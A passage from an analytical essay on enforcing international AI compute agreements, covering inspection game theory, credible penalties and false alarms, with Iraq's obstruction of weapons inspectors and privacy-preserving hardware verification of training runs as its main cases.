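If B always complied, A would stop checking. B would then start cheating, A would start checking again, and so on. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. A checks 40 per cent of the time, because B's expected gain from cheating (0.6 × 4) then equals its expected penalty (0.4 × 6). B cheats 20 per cent of the time, because A's expected loss from not checking (0.2 × 5) then equals the cost of a check.

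If the penalty doubles to 12, A can check only 25 per cent of the time and still leave B with nothing to gain from cheating. B still cheats 20 per cent of the time, because that rate depends only on A's costs. With fewer checks, undetected violations rise from 12 to 15 per cent of rounds. A saves as much on checks as it loses through the extra undetected violations, so the harsher penalty leaves neither side better off. To reduce cheating, A would have to change its own costs. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, B would cheat only 10 per cent of the time.

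Tsebelis applies the argument to international sanctions. If the penalty hurts the target less than the violation benefits it, the target always violates. Once the penalty outweighs the benefit, increasing it further has no lasting effect on how often the target violates.

Other researchers have disputed this surprising result. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, defended it with two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which both have more options. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the players' payoffs depend on each other and the stable mixture does not determine how rational players would act. The evidence for the result is also thin. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that could not confirm that punishment deters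 crime, but this does not show that punishment has no effect.

The model also fits a single government less well than it does a million motorists. B's leaders are unlikely to cheat at random one time in five, so the 20 per cent is better read as the probability A should assign to their cheating. Tsebelis also accepts that a harsher penalty can reduce violations for a while, until the police ease enforcement. That might be enough for an AI agreement meant to gain a few years.

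The result changes if A can credibly commit to a rate of checking. If A checks 41 per cent of the time, B expects to lose slightly by cheating, so it always complies. A then loses 0.41 a round to checking and suffers no violations, whereas without the commitment it loses an average of 1. If the penalty doubles, checking 26 per cent of the time is enough. A more severe penalty therefore lets A check less often without any more cheating, as its supporters hope. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus and colleagues regard it as a natural part of inspection games. Tsebelis finds that even a disciplined police force ends up with the original result, but the police in his model can reduce enforcement as soon as the public complies.

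A would face the same temptation, since it would be paying for checks that found nothing. A treaty could help by fixing the number of inspections and funding the inspectors several years ahead. The number matters because B can keep track of how many inspections are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes the case where A has only a few inspections to spread over a longer time. The table applies the paper's formula to a year divided into months, in which B wants to commit one month-long violation and A has not committed itself in advance. It shows B's expected gain as a share of what B would gain if nobody ever checked.

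| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | One inspection a year | Two inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |

Severe penalties greatly reduce B's expected gain but never to zero, because B can cheat safely once A has used its last inspection. When the penalty is ten times the gain from an undetected violation, a second inspection cuts B's expected gain from 50 to 19 per cent of that amount, while doubling the penalty would cut it only to 34 per cent. The formula assumes that every inspection goes to the right place, which is optimistic when AI sites are hidden.

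### Penalties that hurt the punisher

Inspections cost little compared with an arms race, so B can fairly easily believe that A will carry them out. Most of the penalties large enough to make up for poor monitoring would also hurt A, so B may doubt that A would impose them. Broad sanctions would cut A's own companies off from customers and suppliers, and a military strike could start a war. The table uses invented numbers to show how B's doubt affects the expected penalty.

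| Response | Damage to B | Chance, in B's view, that A would do it | Expected penalty once A has found the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip sales | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Broad trade sanctions | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Military strike | 100 | 2% | 2 |

The strike deters least, even though it does by far the most damage. Real numbers could change this order, but A can't assume that the most damaging threat deters most.

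In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman find that the worst punishment A can credibly threaten is a return to how the two states would behave without an agreement. If A would then tolerate B's arming, it cannot credibly threaten anything worse for a violation, because carrying out the threat would hurt A more than tolerating the violation. If A would instead go to war, war is the worst it can threaten, because B would rather fight than submit to anything worse. The extra punishment of 3.4 in the earlier calculation would solve A's problem in theory, but A may not be able to threaten it credibly.

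Belief in lasting dominance makes B harder to deter, but it also makes A's threats more credible. The more A expects to lose if B succeeds, the greater the losses it will accept to stop B, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a large enough shift in power can make war A's best choice. These threats deter B only if B knows that A holds this belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence by sabotage depends on such shared beliefs, and that it could lead to military escalation if they are missing.

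A could try to commit itself to punishing violations, for example with a law that imposed sanctions automatically after a finding of cheating. This might work for moderate penalties, because leaders who backed down would have to repeal the law in public. It probably would not work for the most severe penalties. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their calculations when survival is at stake.

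A penalty is most credible when imposing it saves A money. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A punishes B partly by ending the reward for compliance, which A has good reason to do once B has cheated. But A can only withdraw a reward it has already begun to provide. The United States is not selling China its best chips, so it cannot punish China by ending those sales.

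## What false alarms do to enforcement

In the calculations so far, A punishes B only when B has cheated. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote to their model that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because B could comply and still be punished.

A small change to the earlier rule shows how much harder. Let f be the chance that A punishes B when it complies, and p the chance that A punishes B when it cheats. Cheating does not pay if

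(p − f)F > (1 − p)G

A penalty deters violations only if p is greater than f, and the smaller the gap, the larger the penalty must be. In the earlier example, A had a 27 per cent chance of exposing a three-month violation, and a penalty of 2.7 times the gain was enough. If A also had a 6 per cent chance of punishing an innocent B over the same period, the penalty would have to be about 3.5 times the gain. If that chance were 20 per cent, the penalty would have to be about 10 times the gain. At 27 per cent no penalty would work, because B would be just as likely to be punished whether or not it violated the agreement.

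False alarms also prevent harsh penalties from making up for poor detection. Suppose A wants to deter B from a three-day training run that A has a 1 per cent chance of detecting, and false alarms occur in 2 per cent of months. The penalty would have to be roughly 120 times B's gain from the run. Even if B complied, it would expect to lose more than twice that gain every month to false alarms, so it would be better off not signing.

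### From a sign to a probability

Suppose A's analysts initially think there is a 5 per cent chance that B has a secret project. They then see a sign that appears in 80 per cent of guilty cases and 10 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 cases with the same starting odds, 50 would be guilty, and 40 of those would show the sign. Of the 950 innocent cases, 95 would show it too. So 40 of the 135 cases with the sign are guilty, or about 30 per cent, which means B is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

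A second sign of the same quality would leave 32 guilty cases and about 10 innocent ones, raising the probability to 77 per cent. This holds only if the two signs are independent, meaning that an innocent state with one sign is no more likely than other innocent states to have the other (and the same for guilty states). If the second report comes from the same informant, the probability stays at 30 per cent, even if two agencies reported his story separately.

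Signs can also overlap when the same innocent activity produces them. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, would have both cooling towers and a steady electrical load. If 60 per cent of the innocent sites with cooling towers also had a steady load, compared with 90 per cent of the guilty ones, seeing both would raise the probability of guilt only to 39 per cent. A record of AI chip deliveries would help more, since a cryptocurrency miner has little use for AI chips.

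The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, and nobody has a good way to choose one because there is no record of past AI agreements from which to count violations. After two independent signs, an ally of B that started at 1 per cent would reach only 39 per cent, while a hawkish official who started at 20 per cent would reach 94 per cent. They could therefore disagree about whether to act even if they interpreted the evidence in exactly the same way.

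If the analysts look for the sign and don't find it, the 5 per cent probability that B is guilty should fall to about 1 per cent. But it won't fall if they think a guilty B would hide the sign. American analysts reasoned much like this about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Coe and Vaynman recount that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts because they knew Iraq was good at concealment.

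### Searching many sites at once

If A's analysts screened all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts with a test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, they would flag 17 to 66 of them. The estimated number of data centres is only a 70 per cent interval, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is probably an undercount because it misses some corporate and Chinese facilities.

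Suppose exactly one of the sites holds a forbidden project, and the test has an 80 per cent chance of flagging it. The table shows what happens if the analysts add more independent tests of the same quality and keep only the sites that every test flags.

| Tests | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that the real project is still flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
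| 1 | 17 to 66 | 80% | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 64% | 16–43% |
| 3 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 51% | 76–92% |

A site that is still flagged after three tests is probably violating the agreement, but there is about an even chance that the analysts have already ruled out the site with the real violation. Adding more tests of the same kind would only replace false alarms with missed violations, though better tests would ease this trade-off.

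Cryptocurrency mines would add false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A test based on power use would flag far more than 5 per cent of them. The original test, with its 5 per cent false alarm rate, would produce 500 to 1,500 false alarms among the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

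### How sure A should be before it acts

Let q be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, C the cost of punishing an innocent state, and B the net benefit of stopping a real violation. (In this formula B stands for the benefit and not for the state.) Acting is worthwhile if qB is larger than (1 − q)C, which means

q > C/(C + B)

If stopping a real violation does four times as much good as punishing an innocent state does harm, A should act once the probability of a violation exceeds 20 per cent, and one sign is enough. If the good and harm are equal, A should wait for 50 per cent, which takes two signs. Courts use standards of proof to set a similar threshold, usually without a number.

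Each response has its own threshold of evidence. An inspection harms an innocent state much less than sanctions do, so A can reasonably ask for an inspection on weaker evidence, as the United States did over a suspected underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea.

People who expect a catastrophe from a missed violation set the threshold for responding very low. In the next table, A loses 5 by responding, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The last two rows add a 10 per cent chance that the response leads to a war in which A would lose another 400, which raises the expected loss from responding to 45.

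| Response | Threshold if a missed violation costs 100 | Threshold if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always works, no danger of war | 5% | 0.5% |
| Always works, 10% chance of war | 45% | 4.5% |
| Works half the time, 10% chance of war | 90% | 9% |

The risk of war raises the threshold for acting because A faces that risk whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. It makes punishing an innocent state worse and stopping a guilty one less valuable. If the chance of war were 25 per cent and a missed violation meant a loss of 100, A should not act even if it were certain of the suspect's guilt.

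The last column is more troubling. Someone who puts the loss at 1,000 would accept a 10 per cent chance of war once the probability of a violation reached 4.5 per cent. The analysts started with 5 per cent, so that person would act before seeing any sign of a violation. Even a clean search would not protect the suspect from the response that carries no danger of war, because it leaves the probability at about 1 per cent, which is still enough to justify that response. A state that knew its rival reasoned this way would gain no safety by complying.

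Someone who fears a catastrophe need not reach this conclusion. If the war could turn nuclear and the loss from it were 5,000, the threshold in the second row would rise to about 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement about acting on suspicion is probably about the size of two losses, the one from a missed violation and the one from a war, and neither is known to within a factor of ten.

The threshold also treats B's behaviour as fixed. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) studies a deterrence game in which the defender sees every real attack but sometimes also sees one that did not happen. The defender retaliates above a threshold of the form C/(C + B). As in Tsebelis's inspection game, each side ends up choosing at random.

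To apply their formulas, suppose B gets 1 if it complies in peace, 2 if it cheats unpunished, 0 if A punishes it for cheating and −1 if A punishes it for nothing. Suppose also that A is willing to retaliate only when it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that B cheated. With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, B cheats 9 per cent of the time and A retaliates after 56 per cent of alarms. If the rate doubles to 20 per cent, B cheats 17 per cent of the time and A retaliates after 63 per cent of alarms. Complying now protects B less, so A has to retaliate after more of the alarms to keep cheating unattractive. Each alarm is also weaker evidence of cheating, so A is willing to retaliate only if B cheats more often. The doubts about Tsebelis's result apply here too, especially if A can commit in advance to how it will respond.

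### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that cooperation can survive false alarms. They studied cartels, in which firms agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and a low price might mean either that a firm has overproduced or only that demand was weak.

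In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all start a price war, returning to ordinary competition for a fixed time before limiting their output again. If the trigger and the length of the price war are right, a firm that produced a little more would gain exactly as much as it lost through the extra risk of starting a price war. So no firm cheats, but weak demand still occasionally sets off a price war.

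The firms fight the price war even though every firm knows that nobody has cheated. If they stopped fighting price wars, any firm could overproduce and blame the market, and holding back would no longer be in anyone's interest. Once a price war starts, each firm does best by competing as long as the others do.

Green and Porter think that the American railway cartel of the 1880s may have worked this way. Estimates suggest the cartel had roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks, so it would have spent about a fifth of its time in punishment. They call this presumptive evidence, and they concede that few industries meet the conditions of their model.

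Suppose that A's monitoring of B produces a false alarm in 2 per cent of months. Even if B never cheats, there is a 91 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. If A imposes a six-month penalty after each alarm, B is under penalty about 11 per cent of the time (6 × 0.02 divided by 1 + 6 × 0.02). If the first alarm instead ends the agreement, the agreement lasts 50 months on average. If ten states were monitored, each with the same false-alarm rate, and the first alarm for any of them ended the agreement, it would last less than six months on average.

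### How long a penalty should last

Shorter punishments waste less of the agreement's value, but they also deter less. The table applies Green and Porter's reasoning to an invented case. The agreement is worth 1 to B in each month that it runs normally and 0 in each month of punishment, and B discounts the future by 1 per cent a month. If B cheats for a month, the chance of punishment rises from 2 per cent to about 12 per cent.

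| Length of penalty | Share of time under penalty, if B complies | Value of the agreement to B, compared with no false alarms | Largest gain from a month's cheating that A can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 98% | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 11% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 32% | 70% | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 55% | 53% | 2.3 |
| Permanent | all of it after the first alarm | 34% | 3.3 |

Replacing a six-month penalty with a permanent one makes the threat between six and seven times as strong, but it also takes away more than half of what the agreement was worth to a compliant B. If the temptation to cheat is small, the six-month penalty is clearly better. Green and Porter note that a well-designed cartel would give up some profit in normal times so that it needed fewer and shorter price wars. An AI agreement might similarly leave each side enough useful AI work that it would gain little by breaking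 the limit.

Another advantage of a fixed term is that the penalty is sure to end, whereas one that lasted until B proved its innocence might not. Green and Porter's price wars end after a set period, without anyone having to confess or be cleared. This helps an innocent B, but a guilty B could also wait out the six months and go on violating the agreement. That problem doesn't arise in their model because no firm in it cheats.

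There are ways to protect the innocent other than making penalties mild. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found that the best schemes of Green and Porter's kind can use only two levels of production. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce later explained that this is because firms that punish less severely have to punish more often, which means acting on evidence that is worse at distinguishing cheating from bad luck.

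In the earlier example, if A acts on one sign, it punishes 80 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent. If it waits for two independent signs, it punishes 64 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent. By the rule for deterrence with false alarms, the penalty then has to be twice as harsh, but an innocent B's expected loss still falls by 80 per cent. This is a good reason to hold back heavy sanctions until the evidence is strong, though a much weaker one if the second sign takes a year to arrive or if A could not credibly threaten the harsher penalty.

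### When the two sides see different things

The firms in a cartel all see the same price, but under an AI agreement A's evidence about B is mostly secret, and B may not know what A thinks it saw. In another of their models, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this makes a large difference. Two states that would both prefer peace interact repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is hostile by nature. If both can see when one has misread the other, B understands why A has turned hostile and keeps cooperating until A reads it correctly, so peace eventually returns.

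If only A knows about the alarm, B sees hostility that it did nothing to provoke. B concludes that A is probably hostile by nature and responds with hostility, which A takes as confirmation of its suspicion. If the two states distrust each other enough at the start, one early mistake can trap them in conflict permanently.

Better monitoring only partly solves the problem. In a version of the model where each side remembers only the other's latest move, reducing false alarms makes conflicts less frequent but longer, because an alarm is more convincing when the system seldom errs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that international organisations help by letting states recognise each other's mistakes. For A, this would mean telling B what it saw, which might reveal A's source.

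States may also misread each other in a consistent direction. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) lists imperfect intelligence as only one source of uncertainty in arms races, alongside deliberate misrepresentation and problems of interpretation and control. If a company in B built a large cluster without its government's knowledge, that would be a problem of control.

Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated states that try to slow an arms race through their actions, without a formal treaty. Some states match the rival's last change, some keep building whatever the rival does, and some answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Downs and Rocke gave the states a bias in how they perceive each other, and noted that a larger bias would make such bargaining almost impossible.

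Suppose each side matches the cuts it sees but sees only 80 per cent of them. A first cut of 10 then brings a reply of 8, the next reply is 6.4, and the tenth is about 1. A bias like this adds up over time, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Green and Porter's result is little help here because it assumes that everyone knows how often the signal misleads.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

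Limited, reversible penalties make sense when both kinds of error are tolerable. A can lift sanctions on an innocent state, and it can catch a guilty one next time. But if a single successful violation could give B lasting dominance, or produce an AI that nobody controlled, A might not get another chance to catch a violation. The gain from violating could be worth hundreds of months of the agreement, and even the permanent penalty in the table only deters gains worth up to about three months.

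Copying the cartel's price war directly would mean suspending the limits on AI for six months and letting both sides train what they liked, which would make matters worse. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, more than 600 times the draft treaty's ban threshold, and the resulting models and knowledge would still exist when the limits returned. A would instead have to suspend something it could later restore, such as trade, payments or access to chips.

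None of those would stop a project that already had its chips. People who think one violation could be decisive therefore look to measures that destroy or disable the project, but an attack on an innocent state cannot be undone either. If A struck after every alarm, the 2 per cent monthly false-alarm rate would give it a 91 per cent chance of attacking an innocent B at least once in ten years. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, A would need to average fewer than one false alarm every 95 years or so.

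## Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection

A can ask to inspect the building in B before taking any harsh action over it. B may refuse even if it has nothing to hide. Many people would still take a refusal as an admission of guilt, because they would expect an innocent B to settle the matter quickly by letting inspectors in.

Treating refusal as guilt works if an inspection does an innocent state no harm. Every innocent state would then accept, if only to distinguish itself from violators, so only a violator would refuse. This approach would also stop violators from blocking every inspection and then citing the lack of evidence against them.

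Some innocent states will refuse inspections that would harm their interests. Suppose state A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that state B is cheating, and that 90 per cent of guilty states and 60 per cent of innocent states would refuse an inspection. B's refusal should then raise A's estimate only to about 7 per cent. A learns less from a refusal when an innocent B would lose more by agreeing, because innocent states are then more likely to refuse.

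### How access can make an agreement unsafe

An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns where the guards stand and what condition the permitted weapons are in. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. More access gives the inspecting state a better chance of catching violations, but it may also help that state attack the inspected state, overthrow its government or win an arms race against it. The inspecting state can promise not to use what it learns, but the inspected state has little reason to believe that.

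An agreement with inspections therefore has to give A enough access that B could not expect to get away with cheating, but not so much that A learns enough to do better by attacking B than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes A needs more access than B can safely give. No agreement is then possible, even though both sides would prefer a working one to an arms race.

In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, A needed a 44 per cent chance of detecting B's attempt to arm in each period. The same numbers also limit how valuable inspections can make an attack to A before the agreement fails. The disputed issues are worth 20 to the two states together, including 1 for the period already under way. Suppose B's future is worth 5 if A catches and punishes it, and 11 if it succeeds in arming. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth about 5.2 to it, so the agreement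 must give B at least that much. This leaves about 13.8 for A. A would attack if the inspections made an attack in the next period worth more than about 14.5 (13.8 after discounting).

The table applies these two limits to invented figures for two versions of B, one with few secrets near the sites A wants to see and one with many.

| Access | Chance of detecting cheating | Value to A of attacking, if B has few secrets nearby | Value to A of attacking, if B has many |
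|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11 | 11 |
| Declared sites, with notice | 30% | 12 | 14 |
| Suspicious sites, at short notice | 50% | 13 | 16 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 90% | 15 | 18 |

If state B has few secrets, it can accept short-notice inspections, which detect enough cheating without making an attack on it worthwhile. None of the inspection options works if B has many secrets, and it would refuse the inspections that state A needs even if it had no intention of arming.

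Without the trade-off, B could open itself completely at no cost, and a refusal would be very suspicious indeed.

Britain refused inspections between the world wars to hide its military weakness. The great powers were discussing limits on land and air forces, and France wanted inspectors to check them. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Anyone who treated the refusal as a sign of guilt would have wrongly concluded that Britain was secretly arming.

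### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq is the best-documented case of a government that obstructed inspectors after it had largely disarmed. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Existing sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq had to declare everything, and inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the declarations and report to the Council. The inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice.

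That summer Saddam Hussein ordered the destruction of Iraq's weapons, but his officials kept no records that could prove it, according to *The Icarus Trap* in War on the Rocks. Iraq also went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law defected and the government had to disclose much more.

The disclosures did little to help Iraq, because inspectors and American officials concluded that it must be hiding more. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the leadership as stuck, since both further admissions and further denials made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions.

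UNSCOM now wanted to inspect Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had run the concealment. That office also guarded Saddam's life. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 then made regime change official American policy, according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*.

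In December 1998, UNSCOM was preparing more surprise visits to what Iraq called "sensitive sites". Ritter (1998) argued in *Saddam's Trap* that the inspectors needed unrestricted access to these sites to verify that Iraq had disarmed. UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

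By the autumn of 2002 the United States was threatening to invade, and Iraq said it would give inspectors unfettered access, including to the presidential sites. Some Americans doubted that inspections could settle anything. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that if inspectors returned and found little, governments might lose the will to keep monitoring Iraq. The inspectors worked from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

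Even real cooperation could look like concealment. At the United Nations in February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to "remove" references to nerve agents. Powell presented this as proof that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. A later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation, and that the officers were clearing away what was left of the old programmes.

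The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government created that May to search for weapons of mass destruction, found no stockpiles, though American forces recovered roughly 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s over the following years. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the ability to rebuild them while he sought relief from sanctions.

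### What Saddam was protecting

Coe and Vaynman think Saddam obstructed the inspectors mainly because he feared they would help the United States overthrow or kill him. They rely heavily on captured recordings of his meetings, in which senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's personal security.

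The better-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and he may have wanted the Iranians to believe that he still had chemical weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, finds this a feasible explanation for why he behaved as he did when he had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it, claiming that the captured records contain plenty of evidence against it and none for it.

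I think the recordings are better evidence than the interrogations, because Saddam made them for his own government and spoke to the FBI as a prisoner. The pattern of obstruction also fits Coe and Vaynman's account better. A ruler who wanted to keep Iran guessing could have blocked inspectors at any plausible weapons site, and had no special reason to concentrate on his palaces and bodyguards. But the same pattern would have been much less help to an analyst in 1998 trying to decide whether Iraq was guilty. The Special Security Office's work had included hiding weapons as well as protecting Saddam, so the analyst would have expected obstruction at its sites whether or not Iraq was guilty.

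*Sanctions with Inspectors* offers a third explanation, arguing that the main obstacle to full openness was Baghdad's doubt that the sanctions would ever end. If Saddam expected the same treatment whatever he revealed, he had little to gain by accepting the risks of inspection. This could be true alongside either of the other explanations.

Each explanation points to a different remedy. Inspectors with no ties to American intelligence might have eased a fear of assassination. A confidential disclosure to Washington might have suited a ruler who was bluffing Iran, though he would have had to trust the Americans to keep it secret. Better inspection procedures would have done little for a leader who expected permanent sanctions, unless the Security Council had also credibly promised to lift them.

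Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up to inspection and there would have been no war. Whether inspection would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded, which scholars still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even perfect inspections might have removed one argument for invading without preventing the war.

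Any inspection that Iraq could tolerate might also have failed to satisfy Washington. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did establish the truth, at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country whose ruler had already fallen, and no government could expect to survive granting that much access.

### How much suspicion Iraq had earned

Other governments were right to be very suspicious of Iraq from the start and to insist on intrusive inspections. Iraq had concealed a large nuclear programme from the IAEA before 1991, and then hid most of a biological programme for four years while inspectors were in the country. Missing records also left gaps that nobody could fill.

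Analysts mistakenly treated Iraq's past deception both as a reason to think that it had weapons and as the reason they could not find any. The CIA's 2006 review faulted its analysts for failing to see events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive. PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the review's admission that analysts spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that what it was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate.

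Old evidence should also count for less as new evidence comes in. Suppose that in late 2002 an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and thought the returning inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of finding them if they existed. When the inspectors found nothing, the official's estimate should have fallen to about 73 per cent, and after an equally good second search that also found nothing, to about 45 per cent. The official could reasonably have stayed suspicious and asked for more time, but should not have become more confident that the stockpiles existed.

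There was better reason to suspect Saddam's intentions, since he apparently hoped to restart the programmes one day. But Powell and others had accused Iraq of hiding existing weapons. His hope of building them later warranted continued monitoring, a much milder response than an invasion.

### What inspectors would learn from an AI cluster

Suppose B declares a large data centre, and A wants to check that no training run there has passed the agreed threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, lists what A's inspectors might ask to see: the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and the training workload itself. From this A could work out how quickly B can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how its best laboratory trains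 models.

Some of what inspectors learn at state B's data centre would help state A's companies compete, and some would help A sabotage the data centre. An agreement that allows sabotage as a last resort therefore gives B an extra reason to keep inspectors away from the power supply and cooling system.

Daley thinks demands for access and fear of spying increase each other. B worries about what A could infer, so it restricts the data it provides. A is then less certain that B is complying, and A's domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to argue for stricter checks. A asks for more access, which makes B worry more. Better AI makes this worse, because a harmless-looking record of chip use may reveal much more when A combines it with satellite images and hiring data. B also has to consider what a future system could extract from data A has kept.

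Daley argues from history and does not measure how strong the effect would be. One example is the negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) gives a reason to expect particular trouble with AI. It compares 24 military technologies on two features. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors would come across.

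| | Few other uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited access |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: agreements almost always failed |

A chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and argues that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed for this reason. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's other forces, but the chapter argues that an inspector of advanced AI models would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using the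 models. It suggests that leading states and companies should instead agree on standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

Coe and Vaynman's argument is stronger against limits on military AI than against a compute threshold. If an agreement bans every training run above a certain size, inspectors do not have to find out whether a run is military or civilian. They mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles. Nobody would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but the powers would have lost their tractors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states would likewise give up the civilian benefits of large training runs. However, inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted running of existing models, in buildings that hold other people's secrets.

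### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

The United States and the Soviet Union partly resolved the trade-off between inspection and secrecy in the 1980s. While negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves and settled for less access. At one Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, they proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The sensor would not have caught every violation, but both sides thought it good enough, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

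Researchers hope to build something similar for AI, a privacy-preserving check that would confirm that B had kept to the limit and tell A as little else as possible. *Agentic Witnessing*, a 2026 paper about auditing in general, describes one design. An AI system examines confidential material, such as a company's code, inside a protected part of a processor. It answers a limited number of the auditor's questions and issues a signed statement of the results, but never releases the material. By the paper's calculation, an auditor trying to abuse the questions could extract only about 80 bits per session, or roughly ten characters of text.

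At that rate, nobody could steal a large model, because copying one with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take 20 billion sessions. But some valuable secrets are very short. One bit is enough to reveal whether a data centre works for the military, and 80 bits are more than enough to reveal its location.

Both sides would also have to trust the processor. If an American company designed it, China might suspect a backdoor, and if China supplied it, the Americans might suspect that it could forge the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this problem by producing evidence from the data entering and leaving a cluster. Someone would still have to work out from that evidence whether the cluster complied.

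*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* identifies two limits on monitoring that better engineering may not remove. First, the inspected state needs to be sure that a monitoring device collects only what the two sides agreed, but the inspecting state may have to prove this by revealing how the device works, which could show the inspected state how to fool the device. Second, the information that proves compliance is sometimes what the inspected state wants to keep secret. If an agreement caps the number of chips, no device can confirm the number without revealing the state's computing capacity to the inspecting state.

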